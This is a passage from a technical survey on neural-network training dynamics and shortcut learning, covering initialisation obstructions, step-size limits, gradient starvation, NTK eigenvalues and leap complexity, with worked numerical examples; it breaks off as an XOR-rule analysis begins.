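Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, work out what the law implies for a whole network with one hidden layer, one output and more than one input. If m units start with negative c, the weights the law allows form 2ᵐ disconnected pieces, one for each pattern of signs among those units' output weights. Many pieces represent the same functions, because reordering the units or rescaling their weights leaves the output unchanged. Counting such pieces as one leaves m +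 1, which differ in how many of the m output weights are positive.

An experiment tested this by training two hidden units to compute −(x₁ + x₂), which requires at least one negative output weight. When both units started with c = −0.1 and positive output weights, gradient descent never found a good fit. The network did learn the function when the second unit started with c = +0.1 instead, because that unit's output weight changed sign. On a small medical data set, networks with more units of positive c reached a lower test loss on average. The improvement depended on the number of such units rather than their share of the network.

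This obstacle is probably rare in large networks. Under Kaiming initialisation, by Nurisso and colleagues' formula, a network with two inputs and two hidden units has a 50% chance of containing a unit with negative c. With 30 inputs and 100 hidden units, the chance is below one in a hundred million. A wide network also almost always contains units of both signs, so a unit with the wrong sign does little harm. Twenty output weights with random signs all agree in only about one in 500,000 starts. With several outputs the obstacle disappears, because one of a unit's output weights can pass through zero while the others grow to compensate.

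Finite steps also break the conservation law. In the one-unit example, a step of size η multiplies c by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. But the unit that started at a = 1 still switches off, because w eventually reaches zero or below at any step size. Weight decay doesn't help either, at least under gradient flow, because it shrinks c towards zero without changing its sign. Adam breaks the law even with tiny steps.

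### When extra width does not help

*Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks* (Holzmüller, 2019) describes an obstacle that becomes more likely as the network gets wider. A ReLU unit with one input computes max(0, wx + b), and its graph bends at x = −b/w. Kaiming initialisation sets every b to zero, so all the bends start at x = 0 and the network's graph is a straight line on each side of it. To fit data that don't lie on two straight lines, training has to move some bends out to where the data are.

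A network with five hidden units can exactly fit the six examples (1, 1), (2, −2), (3, 1), (−1, −1), (−2, 2) and (−3, −1). The best straight line on either side of x = 0 is y = 0, which gives a loss of 1, measured as half the mean squared error. When Holzmüller trained a network with 16 hidden units on these points for 20,000 epochs, its output flattened towards zero and its bends stopped far short of the data.

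The neural tangent kernel (NTK) at this start shows that a small change to the weights can alter only the slope and intercept of the line on each side, which gives the network four adjustable numbers to fit six labels. In a wide network the slopes change fastest, because many units contribute to them. If changing the slopes alone is enough to reach the best pair of lines, the network gets there quickly, the gradient shrinks toward zero, and the bends stop moving.

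Holzmüller proves that the probability of any bend reaching the data falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of hidden units. The theorem assumes that no data lie near x = 0, that the step size is small relative to one over the width, and that the best line on each side passes through the origin, which excludes most data sets. The obstacle also depends on the biases starting at zero, since random biases would spread the bends across the data from the start. Petit and colleagues' wide-network theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the starting weights cover the whole parameter space.

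### Early alignment

When the starting weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so its errors are close to the labels. Each hidden unit's input weights then move along the average of yx (label times input) over the examples on which the unit is active. This changes the direction of the weights long before it makes them large. Many units turn towards the same few directions, and units that share a direction compute no more than one unit could, so a wide network can behave like a very narrow one.

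Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that it can prevent a network from ever fitting its training data. Their theorem makes these assumptions, for n examples with d inputs each:

- The label is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise.
- The distribution of the inputs is symmetric about zero, has a covariance close to the identity, and leaves a gap around the plane where the linear function is zero.
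- Every output weight starts at least twice as large as the norm of the unit's input weights, and the overall scale of the start is at most of order 1/d.
- n is at least of order d³ log d.

With a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data and the width grow, gradient flow then converges to a network that acts as two ReLU units, each the least-squares fit to the examples on its own side of the plane. The network never fits the noise, however long it trains and however wide it is, even though a wide enough network can represent functions that fit every example exactly. The third assumption makes c negative for every unit, so the conservation law fixes the signs of all the output weights.

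The interpolating solution that training misses is worse in this case because it would fit the noise. The least-squares solution's error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks in proportion to d/n. In experiments with five inputs, networks interpolated small training sets and did much worse than least squares on new data. With about 3,000 examples or more, they stopped interpolating and came close to least squares. With ten inputs, the threshold was around 25,000 examples, about eight times as many, which fits the cubic dependence on d. These runs used ordinary Gaussian inputs and starting weights, so the second and third assumptions are probably stricter than necessary. A few units remained unaligned and later fitted a little of the noise.

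Early alignment could also stop a network that relies on a photograph's border colour from memorising the minority examples. Training could then reach a network that uses only the border, but it could not reach a shortcut interpolant, so (A5) could hold only if the tolerance ε exceeds the minority share q.

The bordered photographs, however, are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With 3,072 inputs, d³ log d is more than 200 billion, but there are only 50,000 training examples. Standard image networks can also fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Boursier and Flammarion point to reports of similar thresholds at smaller sample sizes in diffusion models, which generate images, and in transformers that learn new tasks from examples in their input. They regard their theorem as a simple illustration of that behaviour, not an explanation.

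### Parities and the alignment of the start

Some functions are hard to reach because the gradient at a typical starting point contains almost no information about them. A clear example is the full parity, where each of d inputs is +1 or −1 and the label is their product, so flipping any one input flips the label. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a two-layer ReLU network learns this function can depend entirely on the distribution of its starting weights.

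Suppose each input weight of a hidden unit starts at exactly +1 or −1. For a given example, let k be the number of positions where the weight and the input have opposite signs. Then

w·x = d − 2k and x₁x₂⋯x_d = (w₁w₂⋯w_d)(−1)ᵏ

The sum w·x determines k, and k determines the label up to a sign that is fixed for that unit. The unit's output is therefore slightly correlated with the label, and a network can add up many such correlations. Abbe and colleagues prove that, with on the order of d⁴ hidden units, a single gradient step on the output weights classifies every possible input correctly with high probability. With more units, this also works for the product of all but a constant number of the inputs.

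With Gaussian starting weights, each position contributes a different amount to the sum, so w·x no longer reveals k. To measure how much the gradient still depends on the target, Abbe and colleagues define the gradient alignment:

E‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²

Here Γ_f is the average gradient for the target function f, Γ_r is the average gradient when the labels are random coin flips, and the expectation is over the starting weights. For the full parity and a Gaussian start, this quantity is exponentially small in d. If training adds even a little noise to each gradient, the weights move almost exactly as they would on random labels. After any number of steps less than exponential in d, the network's accuracy exceeds 50% by at most an exponentially small amount. The same holds for the product of any subset containing at least half of the inputs.

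Changing the ±1 initial weights can prevent the network from learning the full parity. It still learns after Gaussian noise of size about 1/d is added to them, but noise above some constant size makes the gradient alignment exponentially small again. The theorems don't cover noise levels between these two. In experiments with 50 inputs and a four-layer network, test accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Setting half of the weights to zero prevented learning, and so did drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

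The proof of failure covers full-batch gradient descent with added noise and the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the output and the label. The evidence for the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once its margin reaches 1, is only numerical. Abbe and colleagues summarise an earlier result, from 2022, that used a related measure called initial alignment, which is the largest average correlation between the target and any single unit at the start. That result showed that low initial alignment makes learning fail for some classes of functions, but it did not cover parities of nearly all the inputs.

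A parity could be the core rule in a shortcut problem. For example, the label could be the product of 50 inputs, with one extra input that agrees with the label 95% of the time. From a Gaussian start, the gradient would contain a strong signal from the extra input and almost none from the product. The failure theorem doesn't apply to this mixed task, because the shortcut also contributes a signal to the gradient. But there is no obvious reason why learning the shortcut would make the parity easier to find. If it doesn't, training would reach the shortcut because it can't reach the parity, even though both solutions exist.

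### Step size and curvature

The step size η can also keep gradient descent from reaching a solution, through the limit of 2/η on curvature described earlier. Close to a minimum, along a direction with curvature κ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηκ. When κ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away along that direction. The largest curvature at a point is called its sharpness. *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that starting arbitrarily close to a minimum does not help if the minimum's sharpness is above 2/η.

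Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) proved that the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to any minimum with sharpness above 2/η has zero volume. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem. It requires the loss to have continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires that a gradient step never maps a set of positive volume onto a set of zero volume, and that 1/η does not equal a curvature at any stationary point. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* proves that the volume requirement holds for linear networks and for networks with bounded or analytic activations.

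In some models this limit favours solutions with a low norm. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* gives the example of the loss ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)², whose minima are the points where θ₁θ₂ = 1. The sharpness at each minimum equals the squared parameter norm, θ₁² + θ₂². At a step size of 0.4, gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima whose squared norm is at most 5. Above a step size of 1, it cannot settle at any minimum, because the smallest squared norm among them is 2.

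Matveev and colleagues show that the two properties can also conflict. They study a diagonal network in which the weight on each feature is the square of one trainable number uᵢ, trained on a single example. At an interpolant, the squared parameter norm is Σuᵢ² and the sharpness is 4Σxᵢ²uᵢ². The lowest norm comes from using only the largest feature, and the lowest sharpness from using only the smallest. In the earlier problem with a shortcut of size 2, a core feature of size 1 and a target of 1, this gives:

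| Solution | Squared parameter norm | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut alone | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Core feature alone | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the shortcut supplies a share s of the output, the sharpness is 4(1 + s). When the shortcut is reversed, the model follows the core feature only if s is below one half, which corresponds to a sharpness below 6. So with a step size between 1/3 and 1/2, gradient descent can settle only at interpolants that follow the core feature, even though the shortcut solution has half the squared norm.

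Training leaves the shortcut when the step size is too large, because the output swings above and below the target. Each step multiplies the trainable number for each feature by a factor that depends on the current error. The core feature is half as large as the shortcut feature, so its factor is half as far from 1. If one swing multiplies the shortcut's number by 1.25 and then by 0.8, that number returns to where it was, while the core feature's number is multiplied by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125. Over many swings, the core feature accounts for more of the output, which lowers the sharpness.

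Large steps are not a general remedy for shortcuts, because when the core feature is the larger of the two, the same step sizes rule out the structured solution but not the shortcut. The condition also doesn't guarantee that training converges. Matveev and colleagues found that gradient descent diverged at many step sizes for which flat enough interpolants existed.

They found a similar conflict in larger networks, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer, when they trained each network to a fixed loss from the same small initialization at many step sizes. Below a critical step size, the final norm and sharpness barely changed. Above it, sharpness fell in line with 2 divided by the step size, and the norm generally rose. The critical value was about 2 divided by the greatest sharpness along the gradient-flow path. Theorems about gradient flow may therefore predict the wrong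 solution for step sizes above this value.

The conflict is easiest to interpret for squared error, where interpolants are true minima. Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, and for a linear classifier its curvature shrinks towards zero as the margins grow. The limit can then affect the route training takes without excluding a final direction. The experiments also used full-batch gradient descent, which lacks the noise of small batches.

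### Starting from random labels

Most of these results concern small or simplified networks. In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point in standard image classifiers. They first trained the networks on copies of the pictures that had random labels and a random part blanked out. Creating this starting point required no knowledge of the correct labels.

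For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy depended on both the start and the training method. Every combination below fitted essentially all the training pictures:

| Method used on the correct labels | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

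Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four architectures and four data sets, and plain SGD lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Starting from a network that had memorised random labels, plain SGD moved the weights a distance of only about a fifth of their final norm to fit the correct labels, compared with about 95% from a random initialisation. A network that has memorised random labels is evidently close to solutions that fit the correct labels exactly but generalise poorly.

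Augmentation works by changing which weights count as interpolants, since the network must also fit the altered copies, while weight decay moves the weights even at an interpolant. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum together, the distance from the random-label start to the final weights was 12.4 times the norm of the final weights. The norm of the starting weights must therefore have been at least 11 times that of the final weights, so much of the movement was shrinkage.

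Momentum gives the clearest evidence that the optimiser matters, because it changes neither the loss nor the set of interpolants. Adding it reduced the gap from 28.8 points to 0.2. Liu and colleagues add that a few iterations at a very large learning rate might also let plain SGD escape, so they used standard learning rates to keep that effect out of the comparison.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, by a separate group, reports using the same recipe to reproduce the poor start, a network with zero training loss on the correct labels but 48% test accuracy. From that start, SGD with randomly perturbed labels came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reached from a random start.

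Whether a solution can be reached therefore depends on the start and the optimiser as well as the solution. (A5) is true or false only if it specifies both the start and the optimiser, and evidence from one combination may not apply to another. A result about random initialisation, for example, does not show which solutions a network can reach if its weights come from earlier training on other data.

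## Which feature gradient descent learns first

One of Truong and Truong's arguments for (A5) is that gradient descent learns simple features first and that shortcuts are simple. Researchers have derived the order of learning in several models. The property that makes a feature fast to learn varies between these models, and in none of them is it quite the same as simplicity. It may be the feature's correlation with the label, its size in the input, the number of examples that contain it, or the number of inputs that the network must combine to compute it.

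### Modes that do not interact

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a case in which a network learns one thing before another. Their network has two layers of weights and no non-linearity, and its inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance). A singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs then splits the task into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

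If the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode evolves separately. Let a be a mode's weight into the hidden layer and b its weight out. In suitable units of time, gradient flow on squared error gives da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to u, and it stops when u reaches s. u takes time ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s) to grow from u₀ to half of s. From u₀ = 0.0001, a mode of strength 2 gets halfway at t ≈ 2.48 and a mode of strength 1 at t ≈ 4.61. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one has reached only about 1.4% of its final value.

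This gap depends on having two layers and small initial weights. With one layer, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, so modes that start at zero all complete the same fraction of their growth at any given time. With two layers but a larger starting value, u₀ = 0.1, the weaker mode is already at 33% when the stronger one gets halfway. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula matched simulations with small random initial weights. It also roughly matched a non-linear network on the same task, although they expect the match to vary between problems. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes similar stages in a simplified attention model, where one attention head at a time learns the strongest remaining feature.

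However, independent modes are a poor model of a shortcut. A border colour and an object in a photograph predict the same label, and a network with a single output has only one mode under these assumptions, so we can't use the formula to predict which of the two features the network learns first. Whitening also removes differences in size between features, which matter a great deal in other models.

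### When two features predict the same label

In the earlier diagonal network, a shortcut of size 2 and a core feature of size 1 share a single error. If both weights start at 0.0001, the shortcut's weight grows about 5,000-fold and the core feature's by the square root of that, about 70-fold. The error is then zero, so the core weight stops at 0.007. If the features were independent modes, gradient descent would eventually learn the weaker one too.

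Cross-entropy has a similar effect because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, though it never reaches zero. For two classes, the contribution falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, they supply little gradient for learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and showed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

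*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the training optimum. The paper shows that the stronger feature starves the weaker one in a binary task with two features that share examples. The derivation uses cross-entropy with weight decay, a fixed NTK and an approximation for weak coupling between the features. The "features" here are singular vectors of the network's gradients, which need not correspond to anything recognisable, such as a border. The result describes the optimum, not the order in which the network learns the features.

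In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, with a margin of just 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not change this. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, produced a curved boundary with a larger margin.

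Gradient starvation is only partial if the shortcut sometimes fails. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut differs from the label on a fraction q of examples, the minority. Suppose also that the network has so far used only the shortcut and has fitted it as well as cross-entropy allows. The margin is then ln((1 − q)/q) on majority examples and −ln((1 − q)/q) on minority examples. The average gradient signal for the core feature is 2q(1 − q), compared with 0.5 at the start. At q = 0.05 the signal is 0.095, about a fifth of its initial value, and half of it comes from the minority examples. At q = 0 it keeps shrinking towards zero as the margins grow.

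### Patterns that the kernel fits quickly

When the NTK stays fixed, a network learns a feature early if the feature's values across the training set align with the kernel eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out which features these are for a linear network trained on data in Gaussian clusters. Suppose the cluster means are perpendicular, cluster k holds a share pₖ of the data and has a mean of length mₖ, and every coordinate has variance v within a cluster. The eigenvalue for cluster k is then v + pₖmₖ², so if the means are equally long, the network learns the features of larger clusters faster.

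For example, let q = 0.05 and v = 0.1, with two classes of equal size and means of length 1. Each majority cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each minority cluster 2.5%. The eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the majority patterns 4.6 times as fast as the minority patterns.

The preference for majority clusters also remains after training. Lim and colleagues show that the best linear fit gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size pₖmₖ/(v + pₖmₖ²), which is 0.83 for the majority clusters and 0.20 for the minority ones. This classifier misclassifies about 1.5% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples. As v approaches zero, all the weights approach 1 and the preference disappears, even though the majority patterns still converge faster.

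Controlling the margin does not remove the preference. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the relative weights approach those of the squared-error solution, which still favours the majority clusters. Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins can force a classifier to use only the core feature. The two results are compatible because, in Lim and colleagues' setting, the spread within each cluster prevents a linear classifier from giving every example the same margin.

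To test these ideas on other networks, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a set of labels g as

gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. Availability is between 0 and 1, and it is high when g lines up with the top eigenvectors. They computed it for the true labels and for "shortcut labels" on five data sets. After 1,000 steps of training with cross-entropy, the differences on four of them were:

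| Data set | Shortcut | Availability of shortcut labels minus true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Colour of the digit | 0.098 ± 0.013 |
| Patched-MNIST | Small patch in a corner | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | Features such as gender | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.015 ± 0.045 |

The result for Waterbirds is inconclusive, although with squared error the difference was 0.018 ± 0.008. The comparison is also partly circular on the photographs, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted. In Waterbirds, for instance, a picture gets the shortcut label "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water.

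In the fifth data set, photographs of cats and dogs, the result depended on the starting weights. Most of the training cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. When a ResNet-18 was trained from a random start, the shortcut labels had higher availability and the network relied on them. When it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, the true labels had higher availability and the network relied more on those.

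Availability does not always predict which feature a network will use. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from random weights, the background had lower availability than the true label, but the network's test predictions followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most of them were. The true labels were closer to all-landbird than the background labels were, so they seemed easier to learn.

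### A condition on strength and minority share

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give an exact condition for the shortcut to grow faster at the start of training. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, so its NTK stays fixed, and it trains by gradient flow on the logistic loss.
- The average output over random starts is zero for every input.
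- The output is the sum of two subnetworks that share no weights. One receives only the core part of the input and the other only the shortcut part.
- The shortcut agrees with the label on more than half of the examples.
- The kernel entry for examples i and j is b_c·yᵢyⱼ in the core subnetwork and b_s·aᵢaⱼ in the shortcut subnetwork. Here y is the label, a is the shortcut's value (+1 or −1), and b_c and b_s are the strengths of the two features.

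At the start, every example pushes the output towards its own label with the same average force. These pushes agree in the core subnetwork, whose output grows at the rate b_c/2. In the shortcut subnetwork, the minority examples cancel part of the majority's push, which leaves a rate of b_s(1 − 2q)/2. The shortcut therefore grows faster exactly when

b_s(1 − 2q) > b_c

The shortcut must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at q = 0.05, twice as strong at q = 0.25, and ten times as strong at q = 0.45. When the condition holds, the average margin on minority examples becomes negative as soon as training starts. Fazla and Hashemi observed a similar early lead for the shortcut in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, where the output for the background alone rose much faster than the output for the bird alone.

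In a linear model, the strength of a feature is its squared size. For the earlier classifier, with a shortcut of size 2, a core feature of size 0.5 and q = 0.05, the condition therefore compares 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 with 0.25, the same numbers as in the first gradient step. Fazla and Hashemi also checked their condition on a linear model, but they used the sizes themselves as the strengths. The two versions can give different predictions. Suppose the shortcut is 1.2 times as large as the core feature and q = 0.15. Using sizes, the condition compares 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 with 1 and predicts that the core feature leads. Using squares, it compares 1.44 × 0.7 = 1.008 with 1 and predicts that the shortcut leads.

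The theorem covers only an unspecified period just after the start of training. We can follow the same equations further for strengths of 4 and 0.25, with outputs starting at zero. The shortcut's part of the margin passes 2 after about 3 units of time, but the minority examples stay misclassified until about time 95. After that, the core part grows without limit and the shortcut's part settles near 1.47. The network can't end at a shortcut interpolant in this model, because the kernel contains only the two features and so the network can't memorise exceptions.

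### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines availability more broadly, as how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary the two separately. Each example has a core value and a shortcut value, both drawn from Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the class. Each value multiplies its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Making one direction longer increases that feature's availability without changing its predictivity.

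They trained networks on 3,200 examples with a core predictivity of 0.9 and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values. Because both features are noisy, some reliance on the shortcut is optimal. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even if it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 64 times larger and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. Replacing linear units with ReLU or tanh units also increased the bias. ResNet-18 also favoured the larger shape, even when it was less predictive, in pictures of a circle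 and a square whose colours indicated the class. On Waterbirds, networks recognised the bird better when the background had no colour or covered less of the picture.

Their finding that linear models are relatively unbiased is compatible with the linear examples above because the data differ. With two features and thousands of examples, the best linear weights are unique, and making a feature larger only makes its weight smaller. The single-example problem has many interpolants, so the size of each feature affects which one training reaches. Feature size also affects learning speed in both cases, so a linear model can learn the larger feature first and still end up unbiased.

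Hermann and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a two-layer network. They measure the network's sensitivity to a feature by how much its predictions change when the feature is rescaled. A linear network is always equally sensitive to both features, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of size and mean, where a larger mean corresponds to higher predictivity. By this rule, a ReLU network is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large.

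That number is only a rough guide. The proof assumes very little spread within each class, which would make both features almost perfect predictors of the label. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards. Lim and colleagues object to the small-spread assumption in particular, because in their model it removes the lasting preference for larger clusters.

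In follow-up work, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that a network trained on Colored-MNIST learned colour quickly but relied more on the digit later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut bias. The paper gives a possible reason for this, using a standard result on noisy matrices. If a feature's strength in the data matrix is below the noise level, the corresponding eigenvector is almost unrelated to the feature. Above that level, the squared overlap between them is 1 minus the squared ratio of noise to strength. With a noise level of 1, a shortcut of strength 3 has a squared overlap of 0.89, a core feature of strength 1.2 has 0.31, and a core feature of strength 0.9 has almost none.

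Li and colleagues found in experiments that smaller batches reduced the bias toward the shortcut. They also proved that full-batch training favours the shortcut while minibatch training favours the core feature, but only for a game they use as a model of the network. The players in this game are the training examples, and each has a core strategy and a shortcut strategy. The proof also assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. The experiments are therefore better evidence about batch size than the theorem.

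### How many inputs must be found at once

A label can be difficult to learn when it depends on several inputs jointly and no single input carries information about it. Kernel strength does not capture this difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure it with leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of inputs, where each input is +1 or −1, then put the products in an order and count the inputs in each product that have not appeared in earlier ones. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes this largest count as small as possible.

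The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, because each product adds one new input. The network can find z₁ from the correlation between z₁ and the target, which then makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4, so the network must find all four inputs together. With d inputs in total, the starting gradient's correlation with each of these four is only of order d^(−3/2).

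Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about d^(k−1) steps to learn a target with leap k, where d is the number of inputs, or about d steps if k is 1. With 100 inputs, a leap-1 target would need about 100 steps and a leap-4 target about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of this for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks whose layers train one after the other. In an experiment with 100 inputs and a target made of four products, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group of inputs.

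Suppose that, as in the earlier parity example, one extra input usually agrees with the label, but the core rule is the product of only four inputs. The conjecture suggests that the network would need about d² times as many steps to find the core rule as to find the shortcut. However, the theory assumes independent inputs, and a shortcut depends on the label by design. Leap also cannot distinguish a single-input shortcut from a core rule that combines two inputs, since the formula gives about d steps for both. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem covers this case and needs a finer analysis.

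The leap also depends on the data and the training method. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that if each input has its own random bias towards +1 or −1, most functions of a few inputs have leap 1. For example, if four independent inputs each average 0.5, their product has a covariance of 0.09 with each of them, compared with zero for unbiased inputs.

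Training on the same examples more than once can also remove the difficulty. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that reusing batches can overcome limits set by the leap. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports the same effect for a cubic target that is hard to learn from fresh examples. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), taking two steps on each batch helps only if the steps are large enough. These results mostly concern Gaussian inputs, but ordinary training also passes over the data many times, so it is risky to predict its order of learning from a theory that uses each example once.

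### Are simpler features learned first?

There is strong evidence that networks favour features that are simple in particular ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but every network relied entirely on the digit. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related experiment in which networks favoured a feature that separated the classes with a straight line over one that required several cuts, even when the linear feature had the smaller margin.

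But the common definitions of "simple" are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, distinguishes two of them. Under one, networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Under the other, they learn the average input of each class first, then the correlations between inputs, then more complicated statistics. It adds that if simple patterns happen to be common in the data, networks might really prefer common patterns rather than simple ones. The experiments by Hermann and colleagues raise a similar doubt, because making a feature 64 times larger changes which feature the network uses without making that feature simpler to compute.

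The choice of optimiser can reverse the order in which a network learns features. Dragutinović and colleagues compare gradient flow in a two-layer linear network with an idealised version of Muon. With this version of Muon, all modes grow at the same speed, so a mode of strength s finishes in time proportional to √s. When a mode of strength 1 is complete, a mode of strength 2 is only half complete. Weaker modes therefore finish first, the opposite of the order that Saxe and colleagues derived. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks generally learned simpler mappings faster, but that this relationship reversed for a ResNet trained on images with Adam. The same ResNet trained with SGD showed the usual order.

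Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length. They add the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to correct its mistakes on the training labels, and predict that networks favour the rule with the lower total. For two equally common classes, a shortcut with q = 0.05 needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per example. If a perfect core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it has the lower total once there are more than about 3,500 examples. They found that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark as the training set grew. This result compares training sets of different sizes, so it does not show which feature a network learns first within one run.

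The claim that simpler features are learned first holds for gradient descent from a small initialization when "simpler" means a stronger mode, and for the kernel when it means a larger eigenvalue. It is unreliable when "simpler" means having a shorter description or seeming simple to people. Even where the claim holds, the shortcut may not be learned first, because the core feature can have the larger eigenvalue.

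### From an early lead to a shortcut interpolant

A network that learns the shortcut first can go on either to memorise the minority examples or to learn the core feature. Lim and colleagues found that networks trained on Colored-MNIST followed colour early in training but later reached about 92% test accuracy on digits whose colours no longer predicted the label. The networks did not end up relying on colour alone, but the shortcut still lowered their final accuracy, since the same kind of network scored above 98% when trained on ordinary digits.

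The earlier classifier with private noise coordinates (shortcut 2, core feature 0.5, private noise 10) shows what the later competition depends on. Suppose that q = 0.05 and that the network has learned only the shortcut, fitting it as well as squared error allows. Its output then falls short of the label by 0.1 on each majority example and by 1.9 on each minority example.

Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the core feature now moves every output towards its label at a rate of 0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.048. On a minority example, the private coordinate adds 100 × 1.9/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples this is 0.19, so memorising is four times faster than learning the core feature. With 10,000 examples it is 0.019, and the core feature is 2.5 times faster. The shortcut has the same early lead in both cases, but the network begins to correct its mistakes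 mainly by memorising in the smaller training set and mainly by learning the core feature in the larger one. The speeds are equal at 200 minority examples, but the final classifier switches from the shortcut to the core feature at about 94, because the speeds change as the errors shrink.

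## A proved case: a linear shortcut competing with an XOR rule

Most models in which the order of learning can be derived exactly are linear or have a fixed kernel. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a nonlinear network in which both layers train simultaneously, following it from a random start until it relies on a shortcut.

### The data and the network

Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label follows the XOR rule y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The third input, x₃, equals the label with probability 1 − q. The other d − 3 inputs are coin flips independent of the label.

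The network averages the outputs of p hidden units:

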